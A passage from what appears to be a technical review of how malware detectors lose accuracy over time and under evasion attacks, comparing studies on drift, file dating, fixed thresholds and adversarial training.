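Drift also affects newer apps. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from 2022 and 2023. Without updates, the best conventional detector had an AUT of about 0.64. These results are all for Android, but Kan and colleagues report that drift was weaker for Windows programs and PDF files. A Windows detector may therefore lose much less performance in two years than Drebin did.

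### Two kinds of drift

F1 combines two effects that an operator needs to know separately. New malware that looks less like older malware lowers the TPR. New benign software changes the realised FPR, because more or fewer benign files now score above the frozen threshold.

The table gives an invented example with 10,000 malicious and 90,000 benign files each month. The detector and its threshold stay the same throughout.

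| Month | TPR | Realised FPR | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90.0% | 0.1% | 90 | 0.943 |
| Later, if new files of both kinds score higher | 91.6% | 0.3% | 270 | 0.943 |
| Later, if only the malware has changed | 60.0% | 0.1% | 90 | 0.746 |

In the second row, the FPR has tripled since release, but F1 is unchanged because a 1.6 percentage point rise in the TPR offsets the extra false positives.

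Recalibrating on recent benign files, as Cisco's tool does, corrects the FPR in the second row. It raises the threshold until only 0.1% of benign files score above it, which lowers the TPR somewhat. In the third row, the benign scores haven't changed, so recalibration picks the same threshold, and the detector will keep missing 40% of the malware unless it gets a better model.

### Measurements of the realised FPR over time

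Kan and colleagues' counts suggest that false positives can rise a lot with little effect on summary scores. Drebin had 596 false positives in the first two years of the test and 2,605 in the next two. The later years also had more benign apps, but if the extended dataset kept the original apps and added the rest, the FPR still rose from roughly 0.9% to 2.2%. Yet Kan and colleagues saw no obvious decline in their scores for benign apps, apart from one month.

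*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports the two error rates separately over a much longer period. Its dataset contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, when the source had no valid entries. The malicious apps, about 37% of the total, come from 1,380 families and many one-off programs. The researchers trained four types of detector on 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year for a baseline test, and then tested on 2016–2017 and 2018–2025. They repeated the experiment on API Graph, an older dataset, training on 2012 and testing on 2013, 2014 and 2015–2018.

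The table shows two of the detectors. Each cell gives the results for the three test periods in order, and the TPRs are 100% minus the published miss rates.

| Dataset and detector | TPR | Realised FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, boosted trees | 98.3% → 49.5% → 35.9% | 2.7% → 1.9% → 1.3% | 0.996 → 0.741 → 0.780 |
| LAMDA, linear model | 95.2% → 44.4% → 30.1% | 4.1% → 4.7% → 1.3% | 0.989 → 0.752 → 0.791 |
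| API Graph, boosted trees | 77.6% → 52.3% → 55.0% | 0.33% → 0.48% → 0.61% | 0.989 → 0.959 → 0.957 |
| API Graph, linear model | 73.3% → 54.5% → 55.7% | 0.60% → 2.03% → 1.23% | 0.973 → 0.893 → 0.934 |

The TPR dropped sharply in every row, but the FPR sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On LAMDA, the trees raised fewer false alarms on later data. Recalibrating them to their original FPR would lower the threshold and recover some of the missed malware, but not most of it, because the trees were also much worse at ranking later malicious apps above benign ones. Their AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.996 to 0.741. On API Graph, the linear model's FPR more than tripled between the first two test years while its TPR fell.

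These are averages over whole periods, and results for single years varied widely. On LAMDA, the standard deviation of the trees' TPR was 31 percentage points in the second period and 23 in the third. The baseline also isn't a strict temporal split, because the detectors trained on data from 2014 and were tested on data from December 2013. That probably makes the first drop look somewhat larger than it should.

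Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, plotted the FPR of five detectors trained on apps from 2014 and left unchanged until 2018. The FPR stayed steady on one Android dataset, API Graph, but varied much more on another, Transcendent. The steady FPR isn't necessarily a good sign, because a detector may partly be learning to recognise Google Play apps. Nearly all of API Graph's benign apps are from Google Play, while most of its malware is from VirusShare, a malware collection. In a separate experiment, Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps from one market and malicious apps from another. Its F1 was 0.90 when the test data had the same arrangement and 0.08 when they swapped the markets in the test data.

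None of these studies chose thresholds for a target FPR, and all the rates in the table are well above 0.1%. Transcendent would also be too small for a monthly check at an FPR of 0.1%, because its roughly 5,000 benign apps a month in 2017 and 2018 would produce only about five false positives. EMBER2024 has about 100,000 benign test files for each of roughly three months. That would produce about 100 false positives a month at the same FPR, enough to detect a doubling or tripling of the rate.

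### Results depend on the years chosen

A detector can still score well on a temporal split by chance, if the training year is unusually informative or the test year brings little change. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck, and measured it by training on each year of a dataset and testing on the next. The table shows the AUT of F1 for three detectors on Transcendent.

| Detector | Test on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
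|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

MalScan, which analyses the network of calls between an app's functions, was the best of the three in 2018 but the worst in every other year, though only narrowly in 2017. Testing only on 2018 data would have produced a ranking that was wrong for most purposes.

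Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several successive splits, which they call A-AUT. This is better than using a single split, but four splits are few, and Drebin's lead of 0.02 over DeepDrebin comes almost entirely from 2017. An operator may also care more about the worst year than the average. Operators would get a more direct answer if testers calculated A-AUT from the TPR at a frozen threshold instead of from F1, and reported the realised FPR for each split.

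Averaging over years doesn't remove other differences between datasets. API Graph and Transcendent both meet the three TESSERACT conditions and overlap from 2014 to 2018, yet all five detectors had higher F1 scores on API Graph. API Graph counts an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it, while Transcendent requires four. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt API Graph with a minimum of two products, the AUT of the strongest detector, HCC, fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

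### Why files are hard to date

A temporal split needs a date for every file, but the most obvious dates are unreliable. A Windows program has a compile time in its header, but nothing ensures that it is correct. Attackers forge it to hide how long a campaign has been running or to make a file look like the files around it. The North Korean group Lazarus, for example, copied timestamps from Windows' own calculator and paint programs. Benign files can also have false dates, because some developers replace the timestamp with a fixed marker so that compiling the same source code twice gives identical files.

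The usual alternative is the date somebody first submitted the file to VirusTotal, which proves only that the file existed by then. Older research found that antivirus vendors could see a file 100 days before it reached VirusTotal, and some files never reach it.

In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared the compile time and first submission date of 2.9 million Windows programs in EMBER2024. The median gap was 204 days for benign files and 3,157 days, or more than eight years, for malicious ones. In the test set, only 22% of files had a compile time within 30 days of first submission. Splitting by compile time would therefore put much of the malware in the wrong period. It would also often break TESSERACT's second condition, because malicious files would look years older than benign files that arrived in the same week.

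Raff and Kapoor called a compile time obviously bad if it was zero, before 1995, in or after 2030, more than a day later than the first submission, or identical in at least 1,000 files. By this definition, 33% of the benign test files and 48% of the malicious ones had bad compile times, so a bad timestamp is weak evidence of malice. The 1,000-file criterion accounts for a large part of the malicious total and may be too strict, since thousands of variants made from one compiled program could share a genuine timestamp.

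They then tried to estimate the missing dates with machine learning. Their models identified obviously bad timestamps well (AUC 0.994) but could not order files by first-submission date. The best rank correlation with the true order was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On the main test set, the best estimate of the first-submission date had a median error of 163 days. The training files covered only one year, so guessing the middle of the collection period would be about as accurate. Researchers without access to VirusTotal's dates can't yet replace them with a model's estimates.

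Dates for Android apps have similar problems. Pendlebury and colleagues dated apps by the timestamp in the code file, which matched VirusTotal's first-seen date for the 25,000 apps they checked. Chow and colleagues consider this timestamp unreliable because attackers can easily change it and development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. They also found that VirusTotal's dates for apps from 2021 to 2023 were a poor match for the upload dates on Google Play. They recommend using the date an app appeared in the market.

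The best date to use depends on what the test should measure. Researchers studying how malware develops need the file's creation date, while testers measuring a detector in use need the date customers could first receive the file. For the second purpose, an eight-year-old program that first reaches customers today is a fair test file, even though the training set may contain a related program.

### Products that are retrained often

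Vendors can object that nobody leaves a detector unchanged for four years, so a frozen detector's results in 2018 are weak evidence of how well a product updated on last month's malware performs. McFadden and colleagues describe monthly updates as common in current research, often with a second mechanism that sets aside files for a person to check when the detector is uncertain.

The objection is partly right, because retraining avoided much of the loss seen in the frozen tests. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the apps seen so far, its two-year AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82, and MaMaDroid's rose from 0.32 to 0.68. But Drebin's score was still below the 0.91 from cross-validation, so the random split overstated performance even for a detector retrained monthly on every new app.

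Monthly retraining also needs labels. This experiment used 71,988 over two years, or about 99 a day, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand. Labelling only the 1% of apps with Drebin's least confident predictions took one label a day and raised its AUT to 0.71, more than half of the gain from monthly retraining on all the labels. Vendors can label automatically from antivirus verdicts, but these take about a year to settle. The experiment used settled labels throughout, so a vendor retraining on last month's provisional verdicts would probably do somewhat worse.

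A temporal split can reproduce a vendor's release schedule. The tester trains on everything up to a given month, chooses the threshold on benign files from before that month, tests on the following month, then repeats this a month later. This gives a TPR and a realised FPR for each release. The retraining experiments above report only F1, so they don't show whether each monthly update kept false alarms at the level customers had accepted.

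## Tests that combine attack, passing time and a fixed threshold

Operators face drift and evasion at the same time, and must keep false alarms under a limit. Most published tests either attack files from the training period or measure drift without an attacker. Three studies from 2026 measured both drift and evasion on the same detectors, but only one attacked later files at thresholds set for stated false-positive rates.

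### How drift helps attackers

Drift can make evasion easier even if attackers learn nothing new. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) trained the Android detector Drebin on apps from 2014 and followed its scores through 2015 and 2016. Drebin scores an app by adding up the weights of its features, and flags the app if the score is at least zero. The average score of benign apps hardly changed, but the average for malicious apps fell gradually and dropped below zero after ten months. Malware that Drebin still flagged was probably closer to the threshold than before, so an attacker had to lower its score by less to evade detection.

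The researchers traced the decline to individual features. They multiplied each feature's weight w by m, the monthly change in the share of malicious apps that have it:

monthly change in the average malware score due to this feature = w × m

Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to an app's score, and the share of malicious apps that have it falls by two percentage points a month. That change lowers the average malware score by 0.01 a month. A feature with a negative weight also lowers the average if it becomes more common in malware, as some widely used web addresses did. About 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decline.

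Angioni and colleagues then limited the weights of the least stable features and report that the resulting detector lost performance more slowly than Drebin. They designed it to withstand changes over time rather than attacks. SecSVM, another Android detector, limits all its weights so that an attacker has to change many features. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked SecSVM and other detectors with a model trained to choose which pieces of code from benign apps to add to a malicious app, and when to submit the result to the detector. The attacker practised on a substitute model, then could submit each app to the target up to 20 times and saw only the verdicts. The researchers attacked only malware that every detector in the comparison had flagged. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, 98.2% of this malware evaded SecSVM.

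McFadden and colleagues also ran attacks with malware of different ages against seven detector designs, using three sets of features. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the age of the training data, while the TPR on unaltered malware fell. The last column is the TPR multiplied by 1 minus the ASR.

| Malware from | TPR without attack | ASR | Approximate robust TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training year | 64.4% | 70.0% | 19% |
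| One year later | 36.2% | 78.7% | 8% |
| Two years later | 13.4% | 89.4% | 1.4% |
| Three years later | 5.0% | 95.4% | 0.2% |

The last column is only a rough guide because the TPRs come from detectors trained on apps from 2021, while all but the last ASR also include detectors trained on apps from 2022. Malware that every detector flags is probably harder to disguise than the rest, so the true robust TPRs may be even lower. Nobody updated these detectors after training, so the figures describe the worst case for a vendor that stops releasing updates.

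### Attacks on a detector with monthly updates

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests attacks on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to cope with drift. AdvDA converts each program into an image. Every month it retrains on a fixed set of older labelled files (the source) and 500 labelled files from the current month (the target).

One part of AdvDA's neural network summarises each image in 512 numbers, and another part uses these numbers to classify the file as malicious or benign. A third part tries to tell from the same numbers whether the file is old or recent. Training the first two parts minimises this total:

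error on older files + 0.5 × error on recent files + 0.02 × a measure of how well the third part separates old from recent

The last term rewards the network for producing similar numbers for old and recent files, so what it learns from the many older files should also apply to the recent ones.

The malware dated from March to December 2024 and came from MalwareBazaar, which publishes new samples daily. Files from March to May formed the older set. The researchers updated the detector with files from July, tested it on malware from August, and repeated this each month until December. In each test month, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. For each version of the detector, the researchers set thresholds that gave FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on benign files from the older set, so the test files did not influence the thresholds.

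They used two attacks:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image directly, using full knowledge of the network. It can alter every pixel slightly, by up to 2 or up to 8 units on a scale of 255. The altered image may not correspond to any working program.
- MalGuise changes the program. It redirects function calls through new code at the end of the file, adds instructions that do nothing, and searches for the combination that lowers the score most. The attacker sees the score but knows nothing else about the model except the type of input it uses. The file can grow by at most 5%.

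The researchers compared the undefended detector and eight versions of it hardened by adversarial training. Six trained on images altered by PGD, with two attack strengths and three ways of treating the older files. The other two trained on programs altered by MalGuise. For the target-only version, the researchers altered only the recent malware, and for the source-trained version they altered the older malware as well.

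The table shows five of the nine. All figures are averages over the five test months, and the ASRs also average the three FPRs.

| Training | Clean TPR | ASR of PGD, up to 8 units | ASR of MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% |
| PGD up to 2 units, old and recent files | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| PGD up to 8 units, old and recent files | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| MalGuise, target-only | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
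| MalGuise, source-trained | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

Training against one attack gave no reliable protection against the other. PGD evaded both MalGuise-trained versions every time, even with changes of only 2 units. MalGuise had an ASR of 10% to 15% against the six PGD-trained versions, compared with 13% against the undefended detector. The version in the second row resisted a weak form of PGD but not a stronger one. PGD's ASR against it was 3.2% when changes were limited to 2 units and 75.9% when they were limited to 8.

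The MalGuise results are more relevant to an operator, because a real attacker needs a program that still runs. But the PGD results are direct evidence that a stricter threshold makes evasion easier. Against the version trained on weakly altered recent images and unaltered older ones, the weaker PGD attack had an average ASR of 18% at an FPR of 2%, 27% at 1% and 40% at 0.5%. The true effect may be larger, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions detected, and at a stricter threshold only the highest-scoring files are detected.

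Source training against MalGuise was also slow. An update took 18.4 hours, including 17.7 hours to alter the older malware, while target-only training took about 46 minutes. Li and colleagues think source training reduced detection because altered versions of old programs resemble neither ordinary malware nor recent malware. The altered files also replaced the originals in training. In the studies of raw-byte detectors and Python packages, detection also fell most when training relied most heavily on altered files.

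### What the attack success rates mean for detection

The source-trained version has the lowest ASR against MalGuise, but it would probably detect the least malware under attack. If each ASR held for all the malware that a version detects, the robust TPRs would be:

- no defence: 70.3% × (1 − 0.129) = 61.2%
- target-only: 70.0% × (1 − 0.051) = 66.4%
- source-trained: 31.3% × (1 − 0.032) = 30.3%

These averages could hide differences between operating points. Depending on the FPR, hardening lowered the clean TPR by at most 4 percentage points with target-only training and by 32 to 44 points with source training. The losses alone are enough for a more general comparison. Let c be the clean TPR of the undefended detector. With the smallest loss of 32 points, the source-trained version detects more attacked malware than the undefended one only if:

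(c − 0.32) × 0.968 > c × 0.871

This requires c to be above 3.2, which is impossible because a TPR cannot exceed 1. For the target-only version, with its largest loss of 4 points, the condition is:

(c − 0.04) × 0.949 > c × 0.871

This holds whenever c is above about 0.49, so target-only training would help at any operating point where the undefended detector catches more than about 49% of unaltered malware.

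The assumption that the ASRs apply to all detected malware is weak, because Li and colleagues measured them only on the common malware, meaning the files that all nine versions flagged at a given FPR. This gave every ASR the same denominator. But the version with the lowest clean TPR largely determines which files remain, so adding one poor detector could change the ASR of every other version.

The common sets were small. On average, they included about 20% of the malware, while the undefended detector caught about 70%. The largest, for November at an FPR of 2%, contained 541 of that month's 1,210 malicious files. The smallest, for September at an FPR of 0.5%, contained 54 of 1,337. With only 54 files, one evasion changes the ASR by 1.9 percentage points, which is the whole difference between the two MalGuise-trained versions.

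The undefended detector probably gives many of the remaining files lower scores, so MalGuise may succeed against them much more often than 13% of the time. The source-trained version is still unlikely to have the higher robust TPR. It catches only 31.3% of malware before any attack, so its robust TPR cannot exceed that. The undefended detector still catches about 17% of all malware after the attack, counting only files in the common sets. Its robust TPR would fall below 31.3% only if MalGuise succeeded against more than about 72% of the other malware the detector catches.

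An ASR that high is possible, since MalGuise evaded MalConv on more than 90% of the common malware, but it would be a surprising jump from 13% for the same detector. The case for target-only training is weaker, because its estimated advantage is only about five percentage points and depends on the same assumption. Testers could settle both questions by attacking all the malware that each version detects and publishing those counts alongside the results for the common set.

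The thresholds also depend on few benign files. The researchers collected 16,000 from clean Windows installations and common applications, and assigned half to the older set. If they held back a quarter of these for testing, as they did with the malware, about 2,000 benign files set each threshold. The ratios in the paper's appendix imply a slightly lower number, about 1,700. With 2,000 files, the threshold for an FPR of 0.5% is based on ten false positives, and the true rate could easily be from about 0.24% to 0.9%. A threshold for 0.1% would be based on only two.

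The benign files had no dates, so Li and colleagues assumed that benign software doesn't change over time and drew the files for every period from the same collection. Their test therefore covers drift in malware but not in benign files. They also don't report the realised FPR for the test months.

### Thirty detectors over time and under attack

Ponte and colleagues covered many more detectors in EXE-Bench, but measured drift and evasion on separate files. They trained all 30 detectors on EMBER2017 and calculated three scores between 0 and 1, as well as a score for speed:

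- The deployment score is the F1 on randomly chosen files from the training period.
- The time score is an average F1 on files from 2019 to 2022, weighted by the number of files in each four-month period.
- The attack score is the area under a curve that plots the share of altered malware still detected against the number of bytes changed.

Ponte and colleagues set thresholds for an FPR of 1% and kept them for the later files, except with certified detectors. Those detectors flag a file by majority vote, and changing that rule could invalidate their guarantees, so the team left them at whatever FPR the vote produced.

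| Detector | Deployment | Time | Attack | Operating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | FPR of 1% |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | FPR of 1% |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | FPR of 1% |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | FPR of 1% |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | FPR of 1% |
| BBDnn, voting on fixed-size pieces (certified) | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | Majority vote |
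| BBDnn, voting on copies with random bytes deleted (certified) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | Majority vote |

BBDnn, NGramConv and MalConv are neural networks that read raw bytes, and ResNet18 classifies images of programs. The seven detectors score nearly the same at deployment but differ widely on the other two scores. A detector that copes well with drift may also be easy to evade. NGramConv, for example, had the second-highest time score of all 30 detectors but almost no resistance to attack.

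The attacks used 5,000 unpacked programs from the EMBER test set, which covers the same period as the training data. They replaced an old header that Windows mostly ignores, inserted bytes after the headers, or added sections copied from benign programs. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that using files from the training period favours the detectors. On the Android data, the attack success rate rose from 70% for malware from the training year to 79% for malware from a year later, so the detectors' scores under attack would probably also be lower here on later files.

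The trees' attack score of 0.80 is an average over attacks of different sizes, and it includes altered files made to evade other detectors. It therefore isn't a robust TPR of 80%, because robust TPR depends on the most effective attack against each file. An attacker who targets the trees would probably do better than the score suggests. BBDnn's score has a further weakness because the network reads only the first 100 KB of a file, and many of the inserted sections fell beyond that point. An attacker who knew this could place the new content earlier.

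The certified detectors had lower attack scores than the ordinary BBDnn, even though they were tested only on files altered to evade other models, which is an easier test. Ponte and colleagues didn't attack them directly because that would have taken too much computation. They suggest that the scores were lower because of the voting. If an attacker adds enough content from benign programs, many of the votes come from pieces that look benign. Measuring the guarantees themselves would also have taken too much computation, since the random-deletion method needs about 4,000 altered copies of each file. The results therefore concern how these detectors respond to large changes, which the guarantees don't cover.

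In EXE-Bench, a ResNet18 detector failed against even the weakest attacks. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' explanation for MalGuise's low success against AdvDA. They think AdvDA resisted the attack because it uses a ResNet18 network, which learned from ordinary photographs to ignore small local changes. Both results can be right, because the two detectors differ in training and the attacks change different parts of the file. But an ASR of 13% against one attack is weak evidence that image-based detectors are robust in general.

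The time score relies on compile times, which Raff and Kapoor found to be wrong for many programs. Ponte and colleagues used them because VirusTotal had records for only a third of the files, and many of the dates in those records were later than the collection itself. Removing files with implausible dates left 43,504 of 125,921.

The time score weights periods by size because Area Under Time gives sparse periods too much influence. In the paper's example, a detector with an F1 of 0 on a period with two files and 0.8 on a period with 100 gets an Area Under Time of 0.4 but a weighted average of 0.78. Weighting can instead give large periods too much influence. In the paper's data, the last period has 18,864 files and accounts for 43% of the time score, so a detector that did well in early 2022 could rank highly despite poor results in 2019 and 2020.

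The trees' F1 fell from 0.99 at deployment to an average of 0.78 on later files, but the study gives no TPR or realised FPR for those periods. It also omits adversarial training, because training on so many files would have taken too long and code for some attacks was incomplete or unavailable. The ranking therefore excludes GreedyBlock, the hardening method with the best measured results at an FPR of 0.1%.

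### Keeping a hardened detector up to date

Vendors have to keep updating a hardened detector, and ordinary updates can undo the hardening. McFadden and colleagues tested this on Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They dated the apps by publication, trained detectors on 2021 or 2022, and tested them only on later apps. They repeated each experiment with ten random splits of the training data.

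Their adversarial training had 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker with full knowledge of the detector, collected every evasive app it produced, and retrained the detector on those apps. For active learning, they updated the detector each month with labels for the 400 apps whose classifications were least certain. They also tried a combined method, robust active learning, in which they attacked the malware collected in each update and added the evasive versions to the training data.

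The table averages the results of seven detectors over the test years. F1 is measured on unaltered apps. The ASRs are for an attacker with full knowledge of the original detector and for one who saw only verdicts.

| Method | F1 over time | ASR, full knowledge | ASR, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates or hardening | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
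| Adversarial training, then active learning | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the F1 but left the detectors easy to evade. Adversarial training stopped almost all the attacks but barely improved the F1 on later apps. When the researchers hardened the detectors once and then applied ordinary updates, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from almost zero to about 20%. Robust active learning nearly matched active learning's F1 and kept the ASR below 1%.

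An attacker who adapts would probably achieve much higher ASRs than these. The attackers in this table learned their strategy in the training period and kept it for the rest of the test, while the detectors continued to change. In a separate experiment, attackers with full access to the adversarially trained detectors achieved an average ASR of 9.9%, compared with 0.1%. McFadden and colleagues don't report this test for robust active learning, though it would be the fairest measure of whether that method stays robust.

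How well hardening worked also depended on which changes the attacker could make. The researchers trained detectors against attackers who had only half of the code fragments. The ASR was 8.7% when the test attacker had the same half, but 91.3% when the attacker had all of them. Real attackers can always take code from newly published apps, so a vendor would have to keep adding fragments to its training attacks.

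The results for different attack strategies were better. Detectors trained against the new attack also resisted an older one called APG, whose ASR averaged 16.3%, although it reached 51.2% against one detector, HCC. Training against APG was less effective, leaving the new attack with an ASR of 62.4%. Both attacks choose from the same code fragments, whereas PGD and MalGuise change Windows files in completely different ways. This may explain why some robustness carried over between attacks here but not in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The evidence suggests that hardening can protect against new ways of choosing familiar changes, but not against changes absent from training.

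The study doesn't set a target FPR or report the realised one, so it can't show how much robust active learning reduces detection at a fixed operating point. With 10% malware, an F1 of 0.49 could come from a detector with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 2.6%, or from one with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 9.4%. A detector that flags more apps of every kind is harder to evade, so part of the robustness gain could come from extra false alarms. However, that is unlikely to explain a fall in the ASR from 98% to below 1% with almost no change in F1.

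The effect of adversarial training on F1 also depends on the test period. In the first month, it lowered the average F1 from 0.804 to 0.748 and SecSVM's F1 from 0.787 to 0.608. Over the whole test, it raised the average slightly, from 0.267 to 0.295. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered apps helped most detectors recognise later malware. A lower effective threshold could produce the same pattern, because it adds false alarms immediately and catches more malware as scores decline. Reporting the TPR at the same FPR in both periods would distinguish these explanations.

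Like the Windows study, this one measures ASR only on malware that every compared detector flags. Most later malware falls outside that group, because detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 86.6% of malware from 2023 without any attack. Such a detector's robust TPR on the 2023 malware can't exceed 13.4%, even with an ASR of zero. Updating improves detection, but the study doesn't report TPRs for the updated detectors, so readers can't calculate how much attacked malware detectors updated with robust active learning would catch.

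### What each study held fixed

The table lists the conditions that each study controlled and those that could still change its results.

| Study | Held fixed | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Angioni and colleagues | Training on 2014 and testing on 2015–2016; a threshold at a score of zero | The FPR and the response to an attacker |
| Li and colleagues | Older malware for training and later malware for testing; thresholds for FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%; the same attacked malware for all nine versions | The realised FPR in later months, drift in benign files, and the ASR on malware outside the common set |
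| Ponte and colleagues | The training files; a threshold for an FPR of 1%, except for certified detectors; the settings of each attack | The FPR of certified detectors, the realised FPR on later files, the response to attacks on later malware, and the effect of adversarial training |
| McFadden and colleagues | Publication dates; about 10% malware; the attacker's strategy during the test of updates | The FPR, the response of updated detectors to a retrained attacker, and the ASR on malware that some detectors missed |
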